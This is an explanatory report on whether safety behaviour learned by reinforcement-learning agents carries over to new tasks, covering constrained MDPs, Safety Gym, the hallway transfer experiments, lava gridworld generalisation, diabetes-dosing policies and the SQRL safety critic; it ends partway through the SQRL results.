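# Transfer of learned safety behaviour in lifelong reinforcement learning

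## What it would mean for an agent to carry safety from one task to the next

Transfer of learned safety behaviour is the reuse, in a new task, of what an artificial agent learned about avoiding harm in earlier ones. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, the agent learns by trial and error. A warehouse robot, for example, might spend months moving boxes and learn not to hit the people who walk through the aisles. Its owner then moves it to a workbench to assemble furniture. People still walk past, and being hit would hurt them just as much. If the safety behaviour transfers, the robot will still avoid them.

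Whether a robot that learned to move boxes safely will also be safe at a workbench depends on what it learned. It may have learned to avoid people, or it may have learned something narrower that looks the same from outside, such as keeping to the marked lane, braking when a tall shape fills the front camera, or taking routes on which it happens never to meet anybody. Any of these protects people while the robot is moving boxes. At the workbench there is no lane, a colleague reaches in from the side to hold a table leg, and the danger comes from the arm rather than the wheels.

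### Why a new task brings the danger back

A reinforcement-learning agent acts in an *environment*, which consists of states, the actions open to the agent, and the ways those actions change the state. The *state* is the situation at one moment. For the robot, this means its own position and joint angles, together with the boxes and people around it. A *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, by which the agent chooses an action in each state. After each action the agent receives a number, the *reward*. The function that assigns these numbers defines the task, for example by giving one point per box delivered. The agent learns by trying actions and changing its policy so that the actions that led to more reward become more likely.

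People can get hurt while an agent learns by trial and error. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of simulated test environments, gives the example of a factory arm that begins its training by flailing at random while workers stand nearby. A barrier or an automatic shutdown solves the problem for one arm in one place, but a robot that works among people in many places cannot always rely on either. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper behind that announcement, Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) treat the danger as a natural consequence of trial and error. They add that standard methods with no model of the world and no store of past experience must keep encountering unsafe events to keep learning about them.

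A new task restarts this process. The box-moving policy earns almost no reward at the workbench, so the agent has to try actions it had long stopped trying, including swinging its arm. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) points out that agents in safety research often start without prior knowledge and must explore even to learn what is safe. Starting this way wastes what a robot learned in an earlier job. It learned about people through near misses, and it now has more of them while relearning the same things.

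Training on furniture also changes the network weights that produced the robot's earlier caution. *Lifelong and Continual Learning Dialogue Systems* (2022) describes this effect, known as *catastrophic forgetting*. When a network learns a sequence of tasks, each new task is likely to alter the weights that served the previous ones, and performance on those earlier tasks declines. So the robot may end up less careful than it was on its last day with the boxes, even though nothing in the new task rewards being less careful.

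Engineers can run the dangerous trials in a simulator, and most successes of reinforcement learning have come from training in simulation. The policy must then work outside the simulator, which is itself a form of transfer.

### Reward and cost kept apart

Ray and colleagues give two reasons against making the robot careful by subtracting a fixed penalty from its reward for every mishap. First, a designer cannot know before training how safe a given penalty will make the agent. A small penalty leaves it unsafe, and a severe one may stop it from learning anything. Second, even a fixed penalty that eventually produces a safe policy does not guarantee safety during training.

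They recommend the *constrained Markov decision process* instead, a formal decision problem that they take from Altman's work of 1999 and that researchers still use, as *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does. It has a reward function $r$, a separate *cost function* $c$ that marks harmful states or actions, and a limit $d$ that a person chooses. The agent looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

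$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r(s_t,a_t)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c(s_t,a_t)\right]\le d .$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $T$ is the last step, and $\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}$ is the average over the runs $\tau$ that the policy $\pi$ produces. The goal is to find the policy that collects the most reward on average, among those whose average cost is at most $d$. Some versions give less weight to later steps, or use several cost functions with a limit for each.

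An invented example shows how the separation helps. The robot incurs a cost of 1 whenever it comes within half a metre of a person, and its owner sets $d$ at 10 such approaches per shift. Each box earns one point and each finished chair earns 20. Suppose the robot has only three policies, and each brings it as close to people in one job as in the other.

| Policy | Close approaches per shift | Points, boxes | Points, chairs | Boxes, after a fine of 1 per approach | Chairs, after the same fine |
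|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work at full speed | 40 | 100 | 240 | 60 | 200 |
| Slow down near people | 5 | 80 | 180 | 75 | 175 |
| Stop while anyone is in the area | 0 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 40 |

The limit of 10 rules out full speed in both jobs, and slowing down near people is the best remaining option. The fine also favours slowing down for boxes, by 75 points to 60. For chairs it wrongly favours full speed, by 200 points to 175, because the work earns more points while the danger and the fine stay the same. OpenAI gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays for each collision. If trips pay enough, reckless driving is profitable. With a constraint, the designer picks the acceptable collision rate and the training procedure raises the fine until the car meets it.

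The requirement carries over easily, but the robot still has to find a policy that satisfies it at the workbench, and it may come too close to many people during the search. The limit also applies to an average, so a robot with no close approaches on 99 shifts and 1,000 on the hundredth passes, because it averages exactly 10 per shift. Ray and colleagues mention stricter versions, which bound the probability of a high total, the average of the worst outcomes, or the cost in each state separately.

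Safety Gym applies this formalism to three simulated robots (a point that moves on a plane, a car with two driven wheels and a free-rolling third, and a four-legged walker called Doggo). It has three tasks (reach a goal, press a button, push a box) and five kinds of thing to avoid (dangerous patches of floor, fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins). Ray and colleagues ran episodes of 1,000 steps with a limit of 25 unsafe steps. PPO, a standard algorithm given no information about costs, scored well by behaving unsafely. A version with a self-adjusting penalty cut the cost above the limit to 2.6% of PPO's, averaged over the 18 environments with hazards, and kept 24% of PPO's reward. With Doggo it earned almost no reward. A robot can therefore have a low cost while achieving nothing, so a cost figure from a transfer experiment means little without the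 reward figure. Later benchmarks such as *GUARD* (2023) build on the suite.

### What may change between tasks

Sometimes only the reward changes. The robot stays in its warehouse but counts stock instead of moving boxes. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* addresses this case with a separate "safe agent" that learns a notion of safety for one environment, independent of any task, and then modulates the policies that solve different tasks there. This case is easier than the others, but a new reward still draws the agent into parts of the environment that it never had reason to visit, such as the edge of the loading bay, where it has little experience of danger. Ray and colleagues proposed an experiment that keeps the safety requirements fixed and replaces the task, to test whether an agent stays within its limit despite catastrophic forgetting.

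In other cases the hazards stay the same but their arrangement changes. OATML (2019), a machine-learning group at Oxford, gives the example of a hot oven, which is dangerous to touch even in an unfamiliar room. Safety Gym includes some of this variation. It rearranges the objects at the start of every episode, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising one path. But each of its lidar sensors, which measure where objects lie, detects only one kind of object. The simulator therefore separates vases from pillars in advance, and the agent has to cope only with new positions. In a real kitchen, an agent would also have to recognise an oven that may be a different colour or have its controls on the other side.

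New kinds of hazard are harder to handle. Nothing in the warehouse resembled wood glue, a nail gun or a customer's toddler. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) gives the example of a wet-floor sign, which a robot could treat as just another obstacle to steer around, although the danger is the floor near it. The paper argues that designers cannot write a complete set of precise rules beforehand, because robots will meet contexts that nobody foresaw. Safety Gym contains a mild form of the problem. In the easier version of the goal task, the robot can knock over a vase at no cost, but in the harder version touching one incurs a cost, so indifference to vases becomes a fault. Ray and colleagues ask how quickly an agent can adapt to such new requirements, accepting that it will not meet them immediately.

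Real projects often combine these changes. *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (2026) trains a "teacher" policy in basic driving, using a simpler environment and none of the final task's rewards, then uses it in learning to change lanes on a motorway. Because the reward and the surroundings change together, a good result would not by itself show which of the two changes the learned caution had survived.

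### A lifetime of tasks, and knowledge that fits all of them

*Lifelong reinforcement learning* means learning a sequence of tasks by trial and error, while keeping and reusing what the agent learned from earlier ones. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues, 2020) treats "lifelong" and "continual" as names for the same field. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) is more precise, calling a problem continual if the best agents for it never stop learning. It describes every agent as searching through a set of possible policies. Some agents eventually settle on one, as a program might once it has mastered Go, but in a continual problem any agent that settles does worse than the best agents.

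An engineer can test a finished policy, count its safety violations and approve it. An agent that never stops learning is harder to approve, because its behaviour may have changed since last month's tests. However, working on many tasks gives the agent evidence that a single task cannot. If collisions with people were unsafe when the robot moved boxes, counted stock and swept the floor, it has some reason to expect the same at the workbench.

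This report uses *common-sense safety* to mean knowledge of what is harmful that applies across tasks, such as not striking a person whatever one is building. This is not an established technical term. A closely related term in robotics is *semantic safety*, which Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* as "common-sense" constraints about the world. For example, a robot should not serve peanuts to somebody with an allergy, give a one-year-old whole blueberries or drape a blanket over a space heater. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (2024) adds the example of moving a cup of water above a laptop. A robot cannot recognise these dangers from shapes and distances alone. It has to know that heaters get hot and that blueberries get eaten, and Sinha and colleagues consider it infeasible to list all such constraints.

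Some of this knowledge also depends on circumstances. In another of their examples, turning off a building's electricity is safe only during scheduled maintenance. A lesson that holds across tasks can therefore still have conditions, and an agent that carries it over without them will sometimes be wrong. The Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017) describes common sense in general as a combination of extensive world knowledge, interpretation of what one perceives, and the right type of reasoning for the situation. By that description, a table of forbidden actions could hold only a small part of common sense.

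### The conjecture about cost functions

Ray and colleagues conjecture that constraints make safety requirements easier to learn and to transfer between tasks, and that agents will meet those requirements more robustly. They argue that learning algorithms generally need less data when they exploit the known structure of a problem, because they then search a narrower and more useful set of solutions. Splitting the description of good behaviour into a reward function for what to do and a cost function for what not to do provides such structure. In their example, a cost function for "do not physically strike a human" is relevant whatever the agent has to build, whereas a reward function learned for assembling widgets may be of very little help with doodads.

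The paper does not test this. Its experiments train each agent in one environment, and it lists safe transfer among its suggestions for future work. The argument also depends heavily on its examples, and a different pair would reverse the result. A cost function that limits the gripper's force for carrying glassware would keep the robot from driving a screw, while a reward for finishing an order on time would suit both boxes and chairs. Rewards and costs transfer well when they are stated in general terms. The conjecture is sound insofar as prohibitions on harm often have that form, but nothing about a cost function guarantees it. *Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Learning for Semantic Safe Robot Control* (2026) criticises existing encodings of safety, including dense cost functions, as tightly coupled to individual tasks. Even the rule against striking humans helps only an agent that can recognise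 a human in the new setting.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints* (2024) notes that in the usual formulation the environment's simulator supplies the cost values. An agent may then learn to avoid costs without learning a cost function of its own, and in a new environment with no cost signal it has only its learned behaviour to rely on. The conjecture concerns a *learned* constraint function, which the agent could take to a new task. An ordinary Safety Gym agent's success in a new task would be evidence about its policy, but only indirect evidence about the conjecture.

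Ray and colleagues discuss an older objection to constrained reinforcement learning. Reward functions that looked correct have a record of producing unsafe behaviour. A constrained problem still needs a reward function, and typically cost functions too. A designer who can get the reward function wrong can also get the cost functions wrong, by forgetting a hazard or penalising the wrong thing. Constraints would then only move the specification problem elsewhere. For this reason, many safety researchers have tried to derive objectives from human data, such as people's choices between pairs of behaviours, instead of writing safety specifications by hand.

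They reply that the two approaches are compatible, because techniques that learn a reward function from human data can also learn a cost function. The 2024 work on non-Markovian constraints partly supports this. It proposes a model that learns from stretches of behaviour labelled "safe" or "unsafe", so it needs no numerical costs from the simulator. The reply is fair but does not refute the objection, since human labels can omit a hazard just as a programmer can. Constraints could still save work. If a cost function does transfer, people can examine and correct it once for many tasks, whereas they must check every new reward function. However, any mistake left uncorrected would also transfer to all of those tasks.

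### What could carry the caution over

Some component, in the agent or beside it, has to carry the caution from the aisles to the workbench. The simplest option is to transfer the whole policy. The robot keeps its network and either trains further on furniture (*fine-tuning*) or starts work with no further training (*zero-shot transfer*). Knight and Achiam (2020), in *Safely Transferring to Unsafe Environments with Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, move a policy from a low-stakes environment to a more complex one where mistakes matter more. But a policy mixes caution with the habits of the old job, so it is hard to keep the caution and discard the habits. *Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks* (2021) compared a pre-trained policy with an agent that also had a separate "instinct" network, in a modified Safety Gym. The policy alone reduced violations somewhat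 but did significantly worse than the agent with the extra network.

A *safety critic* estimates the chance that an action in a given state leads to later failure. The estimate doesn't include the old task's reward, so the agent can consult it under any reward. But it still depends on what the agent does next, and a fast robot may be unable to recover from a state where a slow, careful one could. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* tries to measure danger as a property of the state itself, with a model that estimates how near a state is to an unsafe one. The paper gives the example of driving in the wrong lane of a two-lane road, which is unsafe whatever policy the driver follows.

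A prior over actions assigns each action a probability based on earlier tasks, which steers the agent's early trial and error away from actions that usually went wrong. This is weaker than forbidding those actions, because enough reward in the new task can override the prior.

Rules can forbid unsafe actions. The 2024 work on semantically safe manipulation places a filter between a robot's controller and its motors, uses a language model to infer which arrangements of objects are unsafe, and checks commands against those inferences. Because the rules sit outside the controller, retraining it cannot erase them. However, a rule that keeps water away from laptops still fails if the robot mistakes a laptop for a tray.

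Finally, the caution may be stored in some of the network's weights, without a separate rule or predictor. If a robot's avoidance of people depends on an identifiable part of its network, engineers can freeze that part while the rest learns about furniture. But if the same weights also control the arm, freezing them keeps the arm from learning to use a screwdriver.

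## A robot trained among walls is moved among poles and people

In 2020 Knight and Achiam used a simulated hallway to test the simplest of these options, transferring the whole policy. They had in mind a warehouse robot that would arrive with its caution already learned and keep it while adjusting. They expected the policy to need some further training in the new place, but also measured how it did without any.

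### Walls first, then poles or people

The agent earns reward for moving forward down a long, cluttered hallway and incurs a cost for touching an obstacle. In the low-stakes version, the obstacles are walls. The walls shift at random before each episode, and the agent's starting place also varies slightly, so the agent has to watch for obstacles and cannot memorise a route.

Knight and Achiam then moved the agent to one of two high-stakes hallways. In one, poles replace the walls. The agent has never seen a round object and can get stuck trying to pass between two poles. In the other, simulated people replace the walls and act out movements drawn at random from motion-capture recordings. The reward for going forward stays the same throughout, so only the hazards change.

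The experiments used two of the Safety Gym robots. Point controls its heading and speed directly, while the four-legged Doggo has to learn to walk before it can avoid anything. Each has a 50-by-50-pixel camera on its head. In the published experiments this is a depth camera, so each pixel holds a distance instead of a colour. That probably helps transfer, because a grey wall and a person in a blue shirt differ in colour, but in a depth image both are surfaces at some distance.

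### A price that rises until the limit is met

Knight and Achiam hold the agent to its cost limit with a *Lagrange multiplier*, written $\lambda$, which acts as a price on cost. Training solves

$$\max_{\theta}\ \min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ R(\theta)+\alpha H(\theta)-\lambda\,\bigl(C(\theta)-d\bigr).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $R$ for the expected reward, $C$ for the expected cost and $d$ for the limit. The term $H$ measures how varied the agent's actions are, and the small constant $\alpha$ sets how much that variety is rewarded, so that the agent keeps trying different actions.

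The training procedure alternates between two updates. It first changes the weights so that the agent earns more reward after paying $\lambda$ for each unit of cost. A separate network predicts the cost still to come, so the agent can take account of contacts that lie some steps ahead. The procedure then changes the price. In its simplest form, with a step size $\eta$, this second update is

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(C(\theta)-d)\bigr).$$

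The penalty weight rises when the cost is above the limit and falls when the cost is below it, but never drops below zero.

In the invented workbench example, full speed still scored higher than slowing down under a fixed penalty of 1 point per close approach. With a multiplier, the penalty keeps rising while the robot runs at full speed, because full speed breaks the limit. Full speed brings 60 more points than slowing down but also 35 more close approaches, so slowing down scores higher once the penalty passes 60/35, or about 1.7 points per approach. For boxes, the switch comes at 20/35, or about 0.6. The same limit therefore leads to a different penalty in each job, and the owner does not have to guess either one.

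The multiplier adjusts the penalty for collisions only during training. A robot that starts in a new hallway with fixed weights has habits shaped by the penalty that was right for walls, and that penalty does not rise if the robot keeps hitting poles.

### One robot in contact at every step

Knight and Achiam set the limit at 0.01 per step, or 10 over an episode of the maximum 1,000 steps. Their zero-shot results compare agents trained only among walls with agents that learned from scratch in the new hallway.

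| Robot and obstacles | Reward, from scratch | Cost, from scratch | Reward, zero-shot | Cost, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, poles | 1090 | 0.4 | 756 | 1000 |
| Point, people | 1040 | 16 | 935 | 5.5 |
| Doggo, poles | 800 | 1.8 | 877 | 3.1 |
| Doggo, people | 965 | 2.2 | 946 | 3.9 |

Three of the four transfers kept the cost under 10. Doggo lost almost no reward among people, and among poles it earned more than the Doggo trained there. Among people, the transferred Point's cost was about a third of that of the Point trained from scratch, which itself exceeded the limit. The table doesn't show the spread between runs, so a small difference, such as 2.2 against 3.9, may be due to chance.

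The Point robot among poles had a cost of 1000. If each step in contact adds 1 to the cost, as an unsafe step does by default in Safety Gym, the robot was touching a pole at every step of the episode. This contact was avoidable, because the Point that learned in that hallway had a cost of only 0.4. Agents that Knight and Achiam trained without regard for cost averaged costs in the hundreds, so for this robot, careful training among walls was no better than no safety training.

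The robot still earned 69% of its counterpart's reward, so it probably did not spend the whole episode stuck at the start. It may have scraped its way along the poles, or it may have got some distance and then wedged itself between two of them. If touching two poles counts twice, 500 steps wedged there would give the same total. Knight and Achiam do not explain the figure. They write that transferred agents do nearly as well as agents trained from scratch, and that they were surprised how well zero-shot transfer worked, but neither remark fits this robot.

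Doggo crossed the same kind of hallway with the same kind of camera at a cost of 3.1, so a depth image evidently contains enough information to avoid a pole. The difference must come from what each network learned or how each body moves. Doggo's unsteady walking may have given it more practice in recovering from contact, but the experiment did not test that.

The low costs among people also need careful interpretation. A simulated person can fall on top of the robot, so Knight and Achiam count only the first touch of each person. A robot that leaned on somebody for 900 steps would incur the same cost as one that brushed past, so even very bad behaviour could not make the cost climb as it did among poles. Each first touch adds 1 to the cost. Doggo's cost of 3.9 is within the limit, but it means that the robot bumped into about four people on each trip down the hallway, which no warehouse would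 accept.

### Feedback and further training

At every step, the network receives the last reward and the last cost along with the camera image. Knight and Achiam found this feedback crucial, because learning was dramatically less stable without it in both the low-stakes and the high-stakes hallways. An agent that received the feedback learned to step back whenever it incurred a cost. An agent without it could lean against a wall and keep incurring costs, because a small error in its own cost estimate kept it from detecting the contact. In a separate test with Doggo among walls, removing the feedback made the robot significantly less safe.

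Such a reflex should transfer well, because stepping back after a bump works whether the obstacle is a wall or a person. But it needs a sensor that reports contact in the new setting, and it starts only after the first contact. The test without feedback took place among walls, so it does not show how much the reflex contributed to the transfers. The reflex evidently did not prevent the Point robot from failing among poles.

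*Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) gives the agent much more of its own history than earlier work did. The agent receives a record of states, actions, rewards and costs that spans episodes, along with its remaining cost budget. When the goals and obstacles moved to arrangements outside the training range, the agent collected more reward and incurred less cost as its record grew, with its weights fixed. Training also uses a Lagrange multiplier, but the worst episode's cost determines how much the multiplier rises, so low-cost episodes cannot offset a high-cost one.

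Knight and Achiam also let the transferred agents continue training in the new hallway, with the multiplier active again. Their graphs for Doggo show the cost each agent accumulated during training. Among both poles and people, the transferred Doggo accumulated far less cost than a Doggo that learned there from scratch, and it reached comparable reward. The transferred agents had already trained for an equal number of rounds among walls. The method therefore moves most of the collisions to a place where they hurt nobody, as a warehouse owner would want, but it does not save training. Knight and Achiam show no such graph for Point, so it is unclear how long that robot would have needed to stop touching poles.

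### Similarity between the hallways

Knight and Achiam attribute their result mostly to the similarity between the two environments, and conclude that successful transfer depends on it. This caution is fair but hard to apply without a measure of similarity. They call the move to people an extremely difficult transfer problem, because people change the shape of the obstacles and also move. Poles stand still, as walls do, yet the Point robot did badly among poles and passed among people. The different ways of counting cost may explain some of this. Even so, someone who ranked the hallways by how similar they looked would not have predicted the failure among poles.

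They proposed to vary the similarity in future work. *BarrierFormer* (2026) does something like this for one feature, the density of obstacles. Its controllers were trained at a single density for each simulated system and then tested at others without further training. Safety generally fell as density increased, though it remained substantial. Denser obstacles are harder for any robot, so part of the fall would probably have occurred without a transfer.

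The physics can also change while the scene looks the same. *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents* reports that earlier methods made transfer safe only if the dynamics that matter for safety stayed the same in the new environment, and that they rarely do in real deployments. *SPiDR* (2025) reports that policies trained entirely in simulation met their safety constraints on two real robots with no further training. A whole policy can therefore transfer zero-shot to a real robot, at least when designers prepare for the kind of difference the robot will meet.

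Another approach is to train in several harmless environments instead of one. *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent trained this way. The agent learns a model that predicts the results of its actions and how uncertain those predictions are. In the dangerous environment, it avoids actions that could end in catastrophe. It failed less often and earned more reward than strong competing methods in driving, balancing, running and handling objects. A robot that is unsure what a pole will do can slow down, but the hallway agents had no explicit measure of their uncertainty.

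### The same lava on a new map

An agent can fail even when the hazard looks exactly as it did in training and has only changed position. Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Generalizing from a Few Environments in Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, using five-by-five maps that each have walls, one square of lava and one goal. The agent gains a point at the goal and loses a point in the lava. The episode ends when it reaches either one, or after 50 steps with no points. The agents trained on different numbers of maps, up to 1,000, and then had one attempt at each unseen map with no further learning. Kenton and colleagues counted running out of time as an acceptable failure and stepping into the lava as a catastrophe.

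Their standard agent was a deep Q-network, which estimates the future reward of each action and takes the action with the highest estimate. After learning to play near-optimally on 1,000 training maps, it still walked into lava on some unseen ones. The paper plots how often this happened but doesn't give exact figures. The axes are marked only up to 9% or 12%, so most attempts did not end in lava. The unseen maps came from the same source as the training maps and followed the same rules, so this was a far milder change than replacing walls with people.

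In one version of the lava task, the agent saw the whole map. In the other, it saw only the squares around it and uncovered the rest as it moved. Agents solved more unseen maps when they could see everything, but the catastrophe rates were similar, which suggests that difficulty seeing the lava was not the cause. Kenton and colleagues also cite an earlier study of similar mazes in which 10,000 training environments were enough for perfect generalisation, although that study did not measure safety. Building 10,000 warehouses to train a robot would be impractical, and OATML points out that even in simulation, more variety requires a bigger model.

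Two modifications helped. The first was an *ensemble* of nine networks trained independently from different random weights. The agent averages their estimates before it chooses an action. In one example from the paper, a single network rated a step into the lava as the best move, but the average of all nine did not. The second was a *blocker*, a separate classifier trained on stored actions to recognise which ones had ended in catastrophe. If it rates the agent's chosen action as too dangerous, the agent tries its next choice, and if no choice passes, the episode ends.

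Both significantly reduced catastrophes, even with few training maps, but did not eliminate them. With more than 100 training maps, the agent with only a blocker solved fewer unseen maps than the standard agent, possibly because the blocker also stopped safe moves. A blocker also acts only at the last moment, so it can stop a robot from stepping off a ledge but can't help one that is already sliding towards it.

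This weakness matters more in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs and jumps across varied levels. The agent cannot steer in mid-air, and a jump can take about five steps to land in lava. An ensemble of five agents did not significantly reduce catastrophes there. OATML suspects that averaging made the choices inconsistent between steps, so the agent might start one plan and finish another. After training on only 10 levels, disagreement among the five still improved predictions of a catastrophe on the next step. The system could use these predictions to decide when to call a person. Disagreement helped less after training on 200 levels, or for predictions 10 steps ahead.

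### Later tests of the same question

The hallway and lava experiments are six and seven years old, and both used small networks in simple simulations. Newer algorithms have since shown the same kind of failure. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) trained eight constrained algorithms to recommend insulin doses and meals to simulated people with diabetes. Each policy learned on one patient and then advised nine others with no further training.

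Seven of the eight algorithms kept the training patient's blood glucose in the target range for 83% to 89% of the time, compared with 74% to 78% for unseen patients. The eighth did poorly with all patients. The targets were more than 80% of the time in range and a score below 5 on an index of clinical risk. On average, each of the seven met both targets with the training patient and neither target with the unseen patients. Time in range fell from 85% to 75% with the Lagrangian version of PPO, which adjusts its penalty much as Knight and Achiam do.

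Kwon and colleagues argue that training on a single patient makes a policy learn general dynamics instead of memorising many people's traits, but it seems more likely to fit the policy closely to that patient. The lava maps also suggest that variety in training matters. The result is therefore good evidence that meeting a constraint in training does not guarantee safety elsewhere, but it does not show how much less safe a policy trained on 100 patients would become. A change in insulin sensitivity is also harder to notice than a new obstacle, because the agent cannot observe it directly, whereas the poles were in the camera's view.

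They used a *shield* to recover much of the loss from transferring the policy to new patients. The shield predicts further ahead than the blocker. It forecasts how a patient's glucose would respond to each of the actions the policy rates highest, using a model that adapts to the patient from recent data, and steers the policy away from actions that lead out of range. In type 2 patients with insulin pumps, it raised the Lagrangian version of PPO by 14 percentage points, to 93%. Across the algorithms, the average gain in type 1 patients was 6 points. The shield did little for the worst policy, because it mostly chooses among actions the policy already rates highly. A simpler shield with fixed thresholds often made matters worse by giving too much insulin for high glucose and then food for the resulting low.

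In *Beyond Imitation*, Sheng, Bai and colleagues (2026) start from a large model that has already learned to steer from camera images. They freeze the layers that process vision and the lower layers that plan paths, and train only the upper layers with penalties for collisions. On unseen simulated scenes, the success rate rose from 52.0% to 58.7% and collisions became less frequent. Performance also remained stable in environments with unfamiliar geometry. These results are encouraging compared with the Point robot's, but the rate of reaching the goal doesn't measure contact, and Point earned a respectable reward even though it touched poles throughout.

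*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) tests a learned blocker on new objects. Its filter is told in words what the robot must avoid. In one test, cylinders in new colours replaced the cubes from training, much as poles replaced walls in the hallway. The filters transferred to unseen objects, colours and shapes to varying degrees. The scenes were new to the filter, but they probably resembled images in the much larger training data of its underlying vision-language model, which would make the cylinders less new to this system than the poles were to the Point robot.

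## A learned predictor of failure reused on a harder task

The hallway robots' caution was part of their whole policy. In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) introduced SQRL ("safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning"), which gives the agent a second network, a safety critic, that only predicts failure. The agent trains this critic on an easy task where failures do little harm, then uses it to block dangerous actions while learning a harder task.

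SQRL was designed to avoid the need for handwritten safety rules. It is easy to see that a robot has fallen over, but much harder to list in advance the joint angles and speeds that lead to a fall. With SQRL, a person has to identify only the fall itself, and the critic learns from experience what tends to come before it.

### From a fall to a score for every action

The method starts with a failure label, $I(s)$, which is 1 if the state $s$ is a failure and 0 otherwise. A robot lying on its side gets a 1, and the episode ends. A toppling robot still gets a 0 until it lands, so a classifier trained to reproduce the labels would recognise a fall only once it had happened.

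The critic passes the label backwards in time. Its score for taking action $a$ in state $s$ satisfies

$$Q(s,a)=I(s)+\bigl(1-I(s)\bigr)\,\gamma\;\mathbb{E}_{s',a'}\bigl[Q(s',a')\bigr].$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, $a'$ is the action the policy takes there, and $\gamma$ is a discount between 0 and 1. If $s$ is already a failure, the score is 1. Otherwise it is the average score at the next step, multiplied by $\gamma$. An action just before a fall therefore gets a high score, and each earlier action gets a slightly lower one. Training adjusts the network to shrink the difference between the two sides of the equation on recorded steps, much as standard Q-learning does with reward.

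Suppose a robot is standing safely and considers an action that has a 0.1 probability of making it fall on the next step. If it doesn't fall then, it stays safe permanently. The score at the next step is 1 if the robot falls and 0 if it doesn't, so the average is 0.1. With a discount of 0.9, the action scores 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

A *mask* turns these scores into a veto. Given a threshold $\epsilon$, it removes every action that scores above the threshold and rescales the probabilities of the rest:

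$$\bar{\pi}(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\begin{cases}\pi(a\mid s) & \text{if } Q(s,a)\le\epsilon,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A threshold of 0.05 bars the action in the example, while a threshold of 0.2 allows it. (Other methods give the policy a description of the danger as an input and leave the choice of action to the policy.)

The discount strongly affects which actions the mask allows. Srinivasan and colleagues used a default discount of 0.7 and threshold of 0.1. With those values, an action that makes a fall certain $n$ steps later scores $0.7^n$, which is about 0.12 for six steps and 0.08 for seven. The mask would allow the action seven steps before the fall, and the robot would have to find a way to avoid the fall in the remaining steps. The mask also allows small repeated risks. A robot with a 4% chance of failing at every step scores about 0.085, yet it would fail within 30 steps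 about 71% of the time. A low score means that failure is unlikely soon, but the robot may still be likely to fail over a whole working day.

### Pre-training where failure does little harm

The critic needs examples of falls to learn from. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest collecting them in a simulator, with a slow-moving robot, under human supervision, or from existing records such as car accident data. In their experiments, the agent learns a simpler version of the task in simulation. The learning algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), rewards varied actions as well as progress on the task, so the agent encounters many kinds of trouble. The agent also looks for actions that score just below the threshold, because these show most clearly whether the critic separates safe from unsafe actions correctly.

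The critic's training data matters because an action's score depends on what the agent does afterwards. If the robot, early in training, takes a careful step and then lurches sideways and falls, the fall raises the score of the lurch, and the recursive equation passes part of that increase back to the careful step. A critic trained on the behaviour of every past policy would rate many careful steps as dangerous because clumsy policies had taken them and then fallen. The mask would then block those steps for a later, more skilful policy that could have continued safely.

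Srinivasan and colleagues therefore collect the critic's data with the masked policy. After a careful step, the masked policy usually carries on carefully, so the step is recorded as safe. They also keep a small separate store of recent runs for the critic, so old behaviour does not dominate its training.

This is circular because the mask relies on a good critic, which in turn is trained on data from a masked policy. According to the appendix, the critic was so pessimistic early in training that it rejected most safe actions. As a compromise, the implementation draws the next action $a'$ from the unmasked policy when computing the right-hand side of the equation. The trained critic is therefore an estimate for something between the masked and unmasked policies. Unmasked behaviour is generally riskier, so some scores may be too high.

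### The harder task

In the second phase, fine-tuning, the agent starts with its pre-trained policy and receives the reward for the new task. At each step the policy proposes several actions, the mask removes the risky ones, and the agent picks from those left. If every proposal scores above the threshold, the agent takes the lowest-scoring one. In the experiments, these fallback actions typically steadied the robot but limited the reward it could collect for the rest of the episode. Training also uses a Lagrange multiplier, like the one in the hallway experiments, so that the policy learns to propose fewer actions that the mask would remove.

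The fine-tuning algorithm, as printed, updates the policy and the multipliers but not the critic, although the paper elsewhere describes a safety layer that can adapt alongside the policy. If the critic stays fixed, its estimates of danger are based entirely on pre-training. The designers also have to choose the threshold and the discount during pre-training, because testing different values on the harder task would cause the accidents they want to prevent.

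Srinivasan and colleagues tested SQRL on three simulated problems. In the first, a "drunk spider" must reach a goal on a flat map while random noise disturbs its movements. The direct route is a narrow bridge between two lava pits, and a longer route goes around them. All the methods they compared eventually performed well, but only SQRL stayed safe while learning, with a fall rate of 1%.

In the second, a four-legged robot called Minitaur learns to walk at 0.3 metres per second and then has to reach 0.4. While learning the faster speed, it fell around 5% of the time with SQRL and about three times as often with ordinary SAC. The SAC robot had the same kind of pre-training but without a critic, so practice at walking slowly cannot explain the difference. The robot with a critic also learned faster and more steadily. Much of that gain probably came from falling less, since a fall ends the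 episode early and the agent loses both reward and experience.

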